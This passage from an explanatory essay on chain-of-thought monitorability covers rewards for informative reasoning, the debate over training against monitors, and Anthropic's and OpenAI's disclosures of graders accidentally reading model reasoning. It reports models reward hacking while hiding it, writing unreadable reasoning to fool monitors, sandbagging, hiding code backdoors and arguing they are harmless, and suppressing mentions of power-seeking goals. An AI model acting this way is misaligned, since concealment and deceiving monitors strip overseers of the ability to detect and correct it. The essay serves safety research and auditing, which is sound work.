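Later training can also merge the separate weights. Liang and colleagues cite Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose developers trained several specialists and combined their skills in one student. They used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own text and learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to its tokens. If a company did this with a reasoner and a writer, one set of weights would again produce both spans. The student might learn to be candid in its reasoning and polished in its answers, or it might carry some of the polish into its reasoning. Any further reward on its answers could then spill over into its reasoning, as before. None of these studies measured how such a merger affects monitorability, so a company would have to test the merged model itself.

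### The cost of a second writer

Serving two separate models requires enough memory to hold both. Adding Inkling-Small to Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, increases the number of weights by 28 per cent. A second full model of the same size would double the number, but an adapter on a shared base, as in the Qwen runs, needs far less memory. Liang and colleagues warn that the extra calls and handoffs can raise cost and delay, but they counted tokens in the finished transcripts rather than measuring either. The pair with Kimi wrote 7.7 per cent fewer tokens than Kimi alone, while the pair with Nemotron wrote more than Nemotron alone. Writing fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a cheaper system, because each model also has to process what the other has written.

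The honest reporter's main overhead is rereading. The most accurate version runs the adapter over the whole conversation, so the software must process everything again before the review begins. Another version needs less computation because it switches the adapter on only after the answer and reuses the states that the main model has already computed. The researchers expected using these original states, rather than slightly altered ones, to improve accuracy. However, this version averaged 84.8 or 87.3 per cent over exploits and clean answers, depending on the training data, against 96.0 for the version that rereads.

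The researchers suggest that an adapter active during rereading can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour in the earlier text so that the review can pick them up. They propose reserving a few neurons for the reporter that would process the conversation alongside the main model without feeding anything back into it. They haven't built this version. For now, a developer has to choose between a reporter that uses little enough compute to run on every conversation and a more accurate one that might have to be limited to a sample.

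## Rewarding the reasoning for being informative

Reward can still change the reasoning when developers use masks, blind graders or separate weights. Yan and Hewitt also found that a model can stop mentioning a hack in its reasoning even when nothing penalizes the mention. Some researchers therefore want to reward the model for reasoning that reveals what drives its answer. This deliberately puts direct pressure on the reasoning, so it gives up the main idea behind shielding.

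### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

Reading the reasoning can help a monitor only if the reasoning carries information about the output, although the earlier example with two numbers showed that this isn't enough. Anwar and colleagues reward such information anyway, because they can estimate it without labels for which outputs are hacks. They prove that if training only adds information to the reasoning, an ideal monitor gets no worse at predicting any property of the output and gets better at predicting at least one. But that property may not be the one the developer cares about, and real training can also remove information.

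Their reward uses the 16 attempts that GRPO samples for each prompt:

Iᵢ = log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log [ (1/16) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x) ]

- x is the prompt, and zᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning and output of attempt i.
- The first term measures how likely the model considers the output after its own reasoning.
- The second measures how likely it considers the same output, on average, after the reasoning from each attempt in the group.

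The software divides Iᵢ by the output's length and adds min(a · Iᵢ, b) to the reward, where a sets the strength and b is a cap.

Suppose a group has four attempts at a coding problem, two with the same hack and two with the same genuine solution. If the model states its plan in every chain of thought, it might give an output a probability of 0.9 after a chain with the matching plan and 0.1 after a chain with the other plan. The average across the four chains is 0.5, so each attempt gets log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If the chains don't indicate which output will follow, each attempt gets 0. Each attempt also gets 0 if the model uses the hack and admits it all four times, because every chain predicts every output equally well. The reward favours reasoning that distinguishes one attempt from another, so it gives the model little reason to admit a hack it always uses. It would also give the model no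 reason to admit a guess in the bridge example if the output included only the answer, since a guessed "1932" and a researched "1932" are identical.

For comparison, Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding the model for the monitor's accuracy. The model gets +1 if the monitor's verdict on its reasoning matches the truth about its output, and −1 otherwise. This requires knowing which outputs are hacks, so they treat it as an upper reference point.

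They tested both rewards on the three tasks with flawed graders, while also penalizing reasoning that the monitor flagged. With that penalty alone, a hidden hack on the Python task earns 2 points, one for passing the tests and one for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. A genuine solution also earns 2. Adding the accuracy reward raises the genuine solution to 3 and lowers the hidden hack to 1. An admitted hack also earns 1, so the combined reward discourages hacking but doesn't favour admitting a hack over hiding it.

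The last column below follows from the hacking rate and gives the score of a monitor that never flags anything.

| Task | Added to the flawed task reward | Hacking rate | Genuinely correct | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Monitor penalty | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Python | Penalty and information reward | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
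| Python | Penalty and accuracy reward | 5.5% | 79.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Maths | Monitor penalty | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Maths | Penalty and information reward | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Maths | Penalty and accuracy reward | 0.7% | 25.6% | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| Lean | Monitor penalty | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean | Penalty and information reward | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.2% |
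| Lean | Penalty and accuracy reward | 6.3% | 31.9% | 80.8% | 93.7% |

The information reward greatly reduced hacking on all three tasks, even though it needs no labels. The evidence that it preserved monitoring is weaker. With this reward, the monitor was barely more accurate in Python than one that never flags anything, and it was less accurate than that in maths and Lean. High accuracy here mostly reflects how few hacks were left to find, rather than the monitor's ability to find them. The reward also hurt performance in maths, where a model trained with a correct grader solved 23.6 per cent of the problems.

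The information reward also raised the judge's ratings of how completely the reasoning explained the answer. These were between 0.8 and 2.1 out of 4 with the flawed task reward alone, and between 2.5 and 3.3 with the information reward. But a judge can evidently give a high rating to reasoning that leaves out the hack, since in maths the monitor penalty alone produced a score of 3.3 while the model hacked 97 per cent of the time.

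### Where the information reward fell short

The reward was much less reliable on the simple equations, where the model had to answer correctly while convincing a monitor that it would answer incorrectly. Anwar and colleagues report five runs with the 3-billion-parameter model. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and showed its steps. In three, it partly succeeded at both goals, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored in its answer. In the last, the prompt told the monitor not to reject reasoning just because it seemed incomplete, and the model wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest information score, but the model's accuracy fell sharply.

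Unreadable text can score so well because the formula uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code counts as informative if the model can read it. Calculating the reward with another model's probabilities would discourage such codes, but Anwar and colleagues haven't tried this. Even with the information reward, a larger model with 7 billion parameters got the monitor to reject 80 per cent of its chains of thought. When the monitor got the same instruction about incomplete reasoning, the information reward restored nearly all of its accuracy.

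The strength of the reward also needs tuning. On the Python task, a 3-billion-parameter model kept hacking when the cap was low. When the cap was high, the model wrote very simple reasoning and often no usable code. The researchers judged these settings partly by the true hacking rate. A developer who couldn't measure that rate would have trouble choosing the settings, even though the reward needs no labels.

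The obvious way to exploit the reward is to copy the output into the reasoning. In Lean, 53 per cent of the reasoning chains contained the complete output, compared with none under a correct grader. Much of this copying seems to have been drafting, because the model sometimes revised the copied text, and removing that text barely changed the monitor's accuracy. In a separate test on science questions, the researchers told a 120-billion-parameter model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 per cent, although a judge classed only about 1 per cent as deliberate gaming. More capable models may need less prompting to notice what earns reward.

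### Paying the model to admit an influence

A reward can instead target one kind of information directly. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, built 3,810 pairs of prompts that differ only in a planted influence. The influence is extra evidence, a suggested answer, a request to underperform or an incentive to deceive. One judge call reads only the answer and decides whether it matches what the influence was meant to produce. A second reads only the reasoning and decides whether it cites the influence as a reason and commits to that result. The reward depends on both:

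| | Reasoning credits the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

When the answer matches, crediting the influence earns six points more than omitting it. But a model that deceives and says why gets +4, while one that refuses to deceive gets 0. The update covers both the reasoning and the answer, so it can teach the model to follow bad influences openly. A developer would need to offset that incentive before using this reward on a real product.

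The reward can also train the model to falsely admit relying on a suggestion. Every suggested answer in the training data is correct, and such suggestions make up a third of the pairs. A model that solves the problem itself and truthfully says so gets −2, because its answer matches the suggestion but its reasoning doesn't credit it. If the model falsely claims that the suggestion determined its answer, it gets +4.

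Fu and colleagues also tried two methods that train the model to imitate a copy of the original model. The copy gets private guidance to explain what role the influence played, or that it played none, so these methods don't create the same incentive for false admissions. The first method fine-tunes the model on the copy's responses. The second lets the model write its own text and trains it towards the copy's token probabilities, with a mask of 0 on the answer and 1 on the reasoning.

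The evaluation measures how often a monitor detects the influence in cases where the influence caused the result. Some target answers would have appeared without the influence, so the data give only a range for this rate. Suppose the target answer appears in 80 per cent of attempts with the influence and 20 per cent without it, and the monitor flags 60 per cent of the target answers given with the influence. The influence then caused at least three quarters of those answers, and the monitor's detection rate on the caused answers is between 47 and 80 per cent. The researchers multiply each end of the range by the share of non-target attempts that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, which gives two scores out of 100.

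The table shows gains in the higher score. Each range covers three monitors, all different from the judge used in reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on responses | Matching token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.8 to 7.9 | 6.5 to 8.6 | 4.2 to 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8 to 5.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 0.0 to 5.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 9.2 to 30.5 | 7.4 to 19.5 | 2.8 to 11.4 |

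The lower score also rose in 26 of the 27 comparisons. Mistral started at 43 to 48 points, compared with roughly 60 to 76 for the Qwen models, so it had the most room to improve.

The test prompts were new, but their influences came from the same four families as the training data. The results therefore show that the habit of revealing influences carries over to unfamiliar questions, but they don't show that a model will reveal a new kind of influence. Fu and colleagues also didn't test models with a reason to evade the monitor. They used one training seed and caution that higher scores don't establish more faithful reasoning.

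### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

The case for rewarding the reasoning is stronger if reasoning deteriorates without such a reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. *Causal importance* asks whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full text:

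causal importance = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

- T is the number of reasoning tokens.
- pₖ is the probability of the original answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them.
- JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

A value near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started to reason.

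*Sufficiency* measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The software deletes the answer from the text and asks a second model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts agree and 0 if they don't.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, with a reward that depended only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

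Many of these tasks didn't need written reasoning. The researchers repeated the training with models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were about 5 points less accurate on average than the models that answered immediately. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate. This fits the view that models keep using written reasoning when they need it, so we can conclude less from the falling scores about monitoring on harder tasks.

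A little fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made a large difference. The researchers chose eight tasks with scores near zero, trained the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving the final answers out of the loss, and then ran the same outcome-only reinforcement learning. Without the explanations, causal importance fell to about 0.05 and sufficiency to below 0.1. With 64 explanations, they reached about 0.4 and 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent without explanations to between 50 and 63 per cent in the runs with more of them. A developer could therefore improve the reasoning first and still hide it from the grader throughout reinforcement learning.

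Adding either measure to the reward also worked without expert explanations. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the gains remained. A model could presumably raise its causal importance score by putting off its decision until the last few words.

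Neither measure tests for misconduct. A chain of thought can determine the answer and let a reader reconstruct it, yet omit that the model chose the answer to please a user. To get the model to disclose this, the reward would have to depend on what the model says about its motives, which brings back the problem of judging whether an admission is true.

### Training on the monitor's verdict

People who want to shield the reasoning from reward object to any reward that depends on reading it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train on a model's output but never on its method or on the technique used to examine that method. Otherwise, the model learns to defeat the technique when the developer needs it most. The standard example is Baker and colleagues' experiment, which included a monitor in the reward.

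The forum essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* presents arguments from both sides and cautiously favours training on some monitors. It quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who notes that all alignment training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow developers to optimize a model's behaviour but not its internals, and thinks experiments should settle which proxies are safe.

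Several monitors together may also be harder to fool than one. The essay describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. When it faced both monitors, it couldn't use its reasoning to do better without alerting the one that saw the reasoning. This is encouraging, but one experiment doesn't show that a stronger model would also fail to evade both.

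Bronson Schoen, whose comments the essay quotes, replies that the real issue is having a *held-out* detector, one that training has never used. If a developer trains only on behaviour, the reasoning can still reveal a problem. If the developer also trains on the reasoning, clean reasoning could mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned to hide its problems better. Schoen also thinks companies have the burden of proof backwards, because they treat a method as safe until someone shows that it causes concealment.

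The essay also illustrates this with a numerical example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose only 10 per cent of training recipes produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so discarding the models that fail raises the aligned share from 10 to 50 per cent. If the developer trains on the test instead, and models can easily learn to fool it, nearly all of them pass and the aligned share stays at 10 per cent.

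The two sides partly have different rewards in mind. Penalizing a model for admitting a hack encourages concealment, while rewarding an accurate account is meant to encourage disclosure. The essay reports that Daniel Kokotajlo considers rewards for process and for outcomes acceptable separately but not together, and all the reinforcement learning in this section that rewards the reasoning also rewards something about the answer. Advocates of rewarding the reasoning can fairly reply that leaving it unrewarded doesn't keep it informative, and Yu and colleagues' results support them on about half of the tasks. But Fu and colleagues' reward permits false admissions, which would satisfy the judge without showing a monitor what caused the answer, and this supports the defenders of shielding.

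An experiment could test the two positions against each other by training copies of one model on tasks where software can detect every hack. One copy would get only the task reward, from a blind grader. A second would also have its reasoning masked, and a third would get an additional reward for informative reasoning. Researchers would then add kinds of influence that were absent from training, including some that the model has a reason to hide, and use monitors that were not used in training. They would run each prompt with and without the influence to measure how often it changed the answer. They would also include influences that have no effect, to catch false admissions.

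If the advocates are right, the third copy should reveal more of the new influences without making more false admissions, and this advantage should last as training continues. If the defenders of shielding are right, the third copy's score with the training judge should keep rising, but the new monitors should catch no more than they do with the other copies. The comparison would have to use similar numbers of hacks from each copy, because a reward that makes hacking rare can make a monitor look accurate even if the hacks are no easier to detect.

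## Accidental exposure of reasoning to reward at AI companies

To keep a grader from seeing a model's reasoning, the training software must remove the reasoning from everything the grader receives. Large companies can easily get this wrong because they train a model on many kinds of task, and each can have its own reward code. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they put reward pressure on the reasoning of models they later deployed, mostly by mistake.

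### Anthropic's disclosures

The earliest case came more from a missing rule than from faulty code. In a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that training had put some pressure on the model's reasoning. This probably discouraged Opus 4 and an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, but had moved away from it in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on what those models wrote.

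The research organisation METR read drafts of Anthropic's risk report, with and without redactions, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about how training could make reasoning harder to monitor. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests that Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought.

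In a December 2025 revision to the Opus 4.5 system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Two months later, Anthropic reported an exception in the Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026). A technical error had let the reward depend on the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of training episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training, when less training remained to undo their effect. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, where candid reasoning would be particularly useful to a monitor.

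In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected customers. Reward code in a number of training environments had access to the model's reasoning. In some cases, that code included a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The error affected about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all of them involving office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 with both errors.

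Anthropic doesn't know whether the larger error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. One relevant test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete both an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0 per cent for earlier models to 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers a modest but notable change.

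Another test gave more reassurance. Mythos Preview solved maths problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. But the test can't detect information the model has learned to leave out, because a paraphrase would leave it out too.

Anthropic concluded that this and other errors it had found while developing Mythos Preview posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but said the errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

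Redwood Research was more critical, mainly because it thought Anthropic should have changed its process after finding an earlier error of this kind. It guessed that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that all the environments hid the reasoning. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relied little on monitoring their reasoning, so the company may be more careful with measures it depends on more.

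### OpenAI's graders

In its essay, Redwood Research also congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. A system it built to detect when training exposes reasoning to a grader had found several cases in earlier training runs.

In part of the reinforcement learning for several recent OpenAI models, the language models that graded transcripts could read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the transcripts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of the incident.

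OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't done much harm to monitorability. It found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Its monitorability score also stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

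The Redwood reviewer, who saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, mostly agreed. Learning that graders had read the reasoning would have made the reviewer more worried about deploying these models, but OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of that added worry. The rest was mostly about rare disclosures that neither comparison would detect. The score could miss them because of how OpenAI calculates it.

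### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests run the same question with and without an added influence, such as a hint. The monitor has to recognise when the influence changed the answer.
- Process tests use maths and physics problems that experts think have only a few possible methods of solution. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to find one of those methods in the reasoning.
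- Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If an impossible coding task passes all its tests, for example, the model must have tampered with something.

The score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it leaves unflagged)

A perfect monitor scores 1, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that never flags anything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. A monitor that is right in 99 per cent of cases where the model cheats and 99 per cent of cases where it doesn't scores 0.98, however often the model cheats. Plain accuracy does depend on how common the behaviour is, as Anwar and colleagues' results showed.

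Intervention tests need an adjustment because, as in Fu and colleagues' evaluation, nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a model without a hint guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25 per cent of the time. Given the hint, the model follows it 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85 per cent of the time. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must have caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71 per cent, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71 per cent of the hinted answers therefore gets the maximum score for the first factor.

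In this example, though, the hint caused 94 per cent (0.80/0.85) of those answers. A monitor could therefore miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still receive the maximum score. Guan and colleagues chose the lower figure because a developer can measure it, whereas the true share is usually unknown.

Process tests use only the first factor. A wrong answer isn't a reliable negative case, because the model may have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

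Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with better monitorability. The smaller model costs more to run in this case, which is an example of the monitorability tax.

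Guan and colleagues also tracked the score during reinforcement learning of early versions of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable fall in the middle of the Codex Max run. The score largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI was then using, but cautioned that they had studied only two runs.

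One apparent decline in the o3 run was a statistical error. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model had almost stopped underperforming deliberately on the sandbagging test, so most of the remaining measured effects were chance differences, with no motive for a monitor to find. The researchers now split the samples for each question, using 60 per cent to decide whether the influence had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. Too few questions now qualify late in the run to report a score. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models, as long as reading their reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy.

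### What an unchanged score can't rule out

Guan and colleagues tested whether their score would detect a loss of monitorability by training models to be harder to monitor. In one run, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. The score fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. Some of its reasoning shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel".

In another run, the researchers penalized reasoning that mentioned any of three topics relevant to the tests, including reward hacking. The score fell on only one of 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, and only slightly. The researchers suspect that the three topics rarely came up during training. It is encouraging that penalizing a few topics didn't make the model less open about everything. But the average score across evaluations may barely change if training suppresses one kind of disclosure.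 A fall of 0.2 on one of 13 equally weighted evaluations lowers the average by about 0.015, and suppressing a disclosure that no evaluation covers would not lower it at all.

The Redwood Research reviewer describes how this could have happened to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1 per cent of the transcripts that the affected grader scored, the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power. Suppose also that the grader lowered the reward for those transcripts and ignored the reasoning in all the others. The share of all transcripts in which training penalized the disclosure would be:

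1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 15 transcripts in a million. The review's figure is ten times higher, which would be correct if the model mentioned the goal in 1 per cent of the affected transcripts.

Comparing the graders wouldn't reveal this. The reviewer suggests that two blind graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3 per cent of the time, so a change in 0.1 per cent of the scores would be indistinguishable from ordinary disagreement. The monitorability score wouldn't reveal it either, unless one of the tests happened to draw out the same goal.

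Penalizing a few transcripts can still have a strong effect on the behaviour. Suppose the software uses GRPO with 16 attempts at a task. Fifteen earn a reward of 1, and the one that mentions the goal earns 0. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the penalized attempt gets an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the others gets about +0.26. Because the penalty is rare within the group, the training signal against the penalized attempt is about 15 times as strong as the signal in favour of any other attempt.

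Whether this would be enough to remove the disclosure depends on how much training OpenAI did, which it keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, 0.0015% of it would be 150 million tokens, or 15,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. That is slightly more than the 12,800 transcripts that a research run would use in 200 steps of 64 transcripts each.

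The reviewer thought the amount of affected training might be larger than in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. Correcting the arithmetic makes that less likely, but 15,000 penalized transcripts could still be enough to teach a model to leave something out of its reasoning.

OpenAI also has evidence against the scenario. It ran several experiments to measure how much grading of a model's reasoning it takes to change that reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, which include how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions of a bad goal might respond to training at a different speed, so the reviewer would like OpenAI to test that directly.

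OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The staff may have read enough transcripts to notice if one in a thousand mentioned a wish for power. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the exposure taught these models to suppress mentions of such goals or other concerning material.

A grader could also respond to the reasoning only slightly, for example by changing its score by one point out of ten in 1 per cent of cases. To estimate the pressure from such a grader, the reviewer proposes comparing the effect of the reasoning on the reward with the overall variation in the reward:

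equivalent training = N × (standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on reward / standard deviation of all rewards)

N is the number of transcripts. If the ratio is one in 10,000, training on a billion transcripts should change the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 transcripts whose rewards depend only on the reasoning. This estimate assumes the simplest policy-gradient methods with small steps, and may not hold exactly in practice. The reviewer expects pressure spread this widely would probably show up in the monitorability score before it became dangerous.

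Even if training had removed a rare disclosure, a monitor could probably still catch the model planning something harmful, because the model would need to reason about its plan. But the company would lose evidence that could have revealed the model's bad goals before it acted on them. The company could also lose this kind of evidence about successor models if it trained them on the model's outputs.

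### Finding exposed reasoning

Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have found the larger error by having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. The table shows the chance that such a sample would include at least one exposed transcript.

| Incident | Share of training exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | Over 99.9% |
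| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

Reading random samples works well for the two larger incidents, provided the reader knows that graders aren't supposed to see reasoning. An auditor would need about 30,000 random samples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that affects 0.01 per cent of episodes. Redwood Research suggests that some audits should concentrate on especially influential parts of training, such as the end, where Opus 4.6's smaller error was more common.

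A developer can also test the reward code automatically by changing only the reasoning in a random transcript and scoring it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning must be reaching the reward code. This test can find a leak that nobody anticipated, but it could miss one where the grader receives all the reasoning and the reasoning changes the score in only one transcript in a thousand. Searching the grader's input for the text of the reasoning would catch that leak even if the reward doesn't change.

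Verma recommends that the software stop a run unless the gradient mask has one entry per token, contains only zeros and ones, and includes at least one 1. Someone should also look at a decoded example to confirm that the mask covers the right text. More broadly, he advises checking the mask a setting produces instead of trusting the setting's name. All of these checks can pass while the grader reads the whole transcript, so a blind grader needs a separate check on its input.

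These checks need not take much staff time. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training might have taken a couple of weeks. It acknowledges that it is speculating about how Anthropic works. It also notes that an audit before the first run is harder, because the company may not yet have a representative sample of its environments.

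Outside review also helps. After the Redwood Research reviewer struggled to evaluate some of OpenAI's main claims, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publishing. Readers still have to trust OpenAI a good deal. The reviewer finds its account reasonable if the missing details support its conclusions, but not at all convincing if the company might have reported only favourable evidence.

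A reviewer also depends on what the company knows about its own training. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and published a review in March 2026. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but it criticized the strength of the reasoning and analysis in several places. Less than a month later, Anthropic disclosed that the larger error had affected Opus 4.6.

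### Pressure that these checks would miss

The Redwood reviewer thinks it would be a mistake for companies or campaigners to focus too much on these accidents. Fine-tuning on older models' outputs and spillover from rewards on the output could easily have affected monitorability more than a grader that had access to 1.5 per cent of transcripts.

Anthropic's account shows how fine-tuning can pass on the effects of pressure applied to earlier models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of this data with filters that could read the reasoning. Scanning the current run's graders would reveal neither influence.

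Claude models have become less likely to reveal a secret task in their reasoning, for reasons that are unclear. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.5's reasoning mentioned its harmful side task in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic suggested that the drop might come from fine-tuning on earlier models' reasoning or from the model's occasional habit of writing similar reasoning in its visible answers. The larger exposure error, which Anthropic disclosed two months later, is a third possible cause.

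Older models don't show a simple relationship between training pressure on their reasoning and their ability to keep a task out of it. Anthropic's training put pressure on the reasoning of both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, but Sonnet 3.7 could sometimes avoid mentioning its side task and Opus 4 never could. Guan and colleagues also found that Sonnet 3.7 had the least monitorable reasoning of the models they compared. That fits with the pressure Anthropic described, but all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

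Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of Anthropic's training. He doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. In his view, Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer. Like Zhu and colleagues' much smaller models, it sometimes reasons in the answer, which graders are supposed to read. Training that makes this visible reasoning more presentable could then affect the hidden reasoning too.

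The larger Anthropic error affected only three kinds of task, so it could help test some of these explanations. A reader of Redwood Research's essay suggested comparing how well the model controls its reasoning on those tasks and on software engineering. If Mythos Preview controlled its reasoning better in office work than in programming, that would be evidence that the graders' access to its reasoning had an effect. Similar results on both would fit inherited habits or spillover better, but they wouldn't rule out an effect from the graders, since pressure on one kind of task can change a model's reasoning on others.
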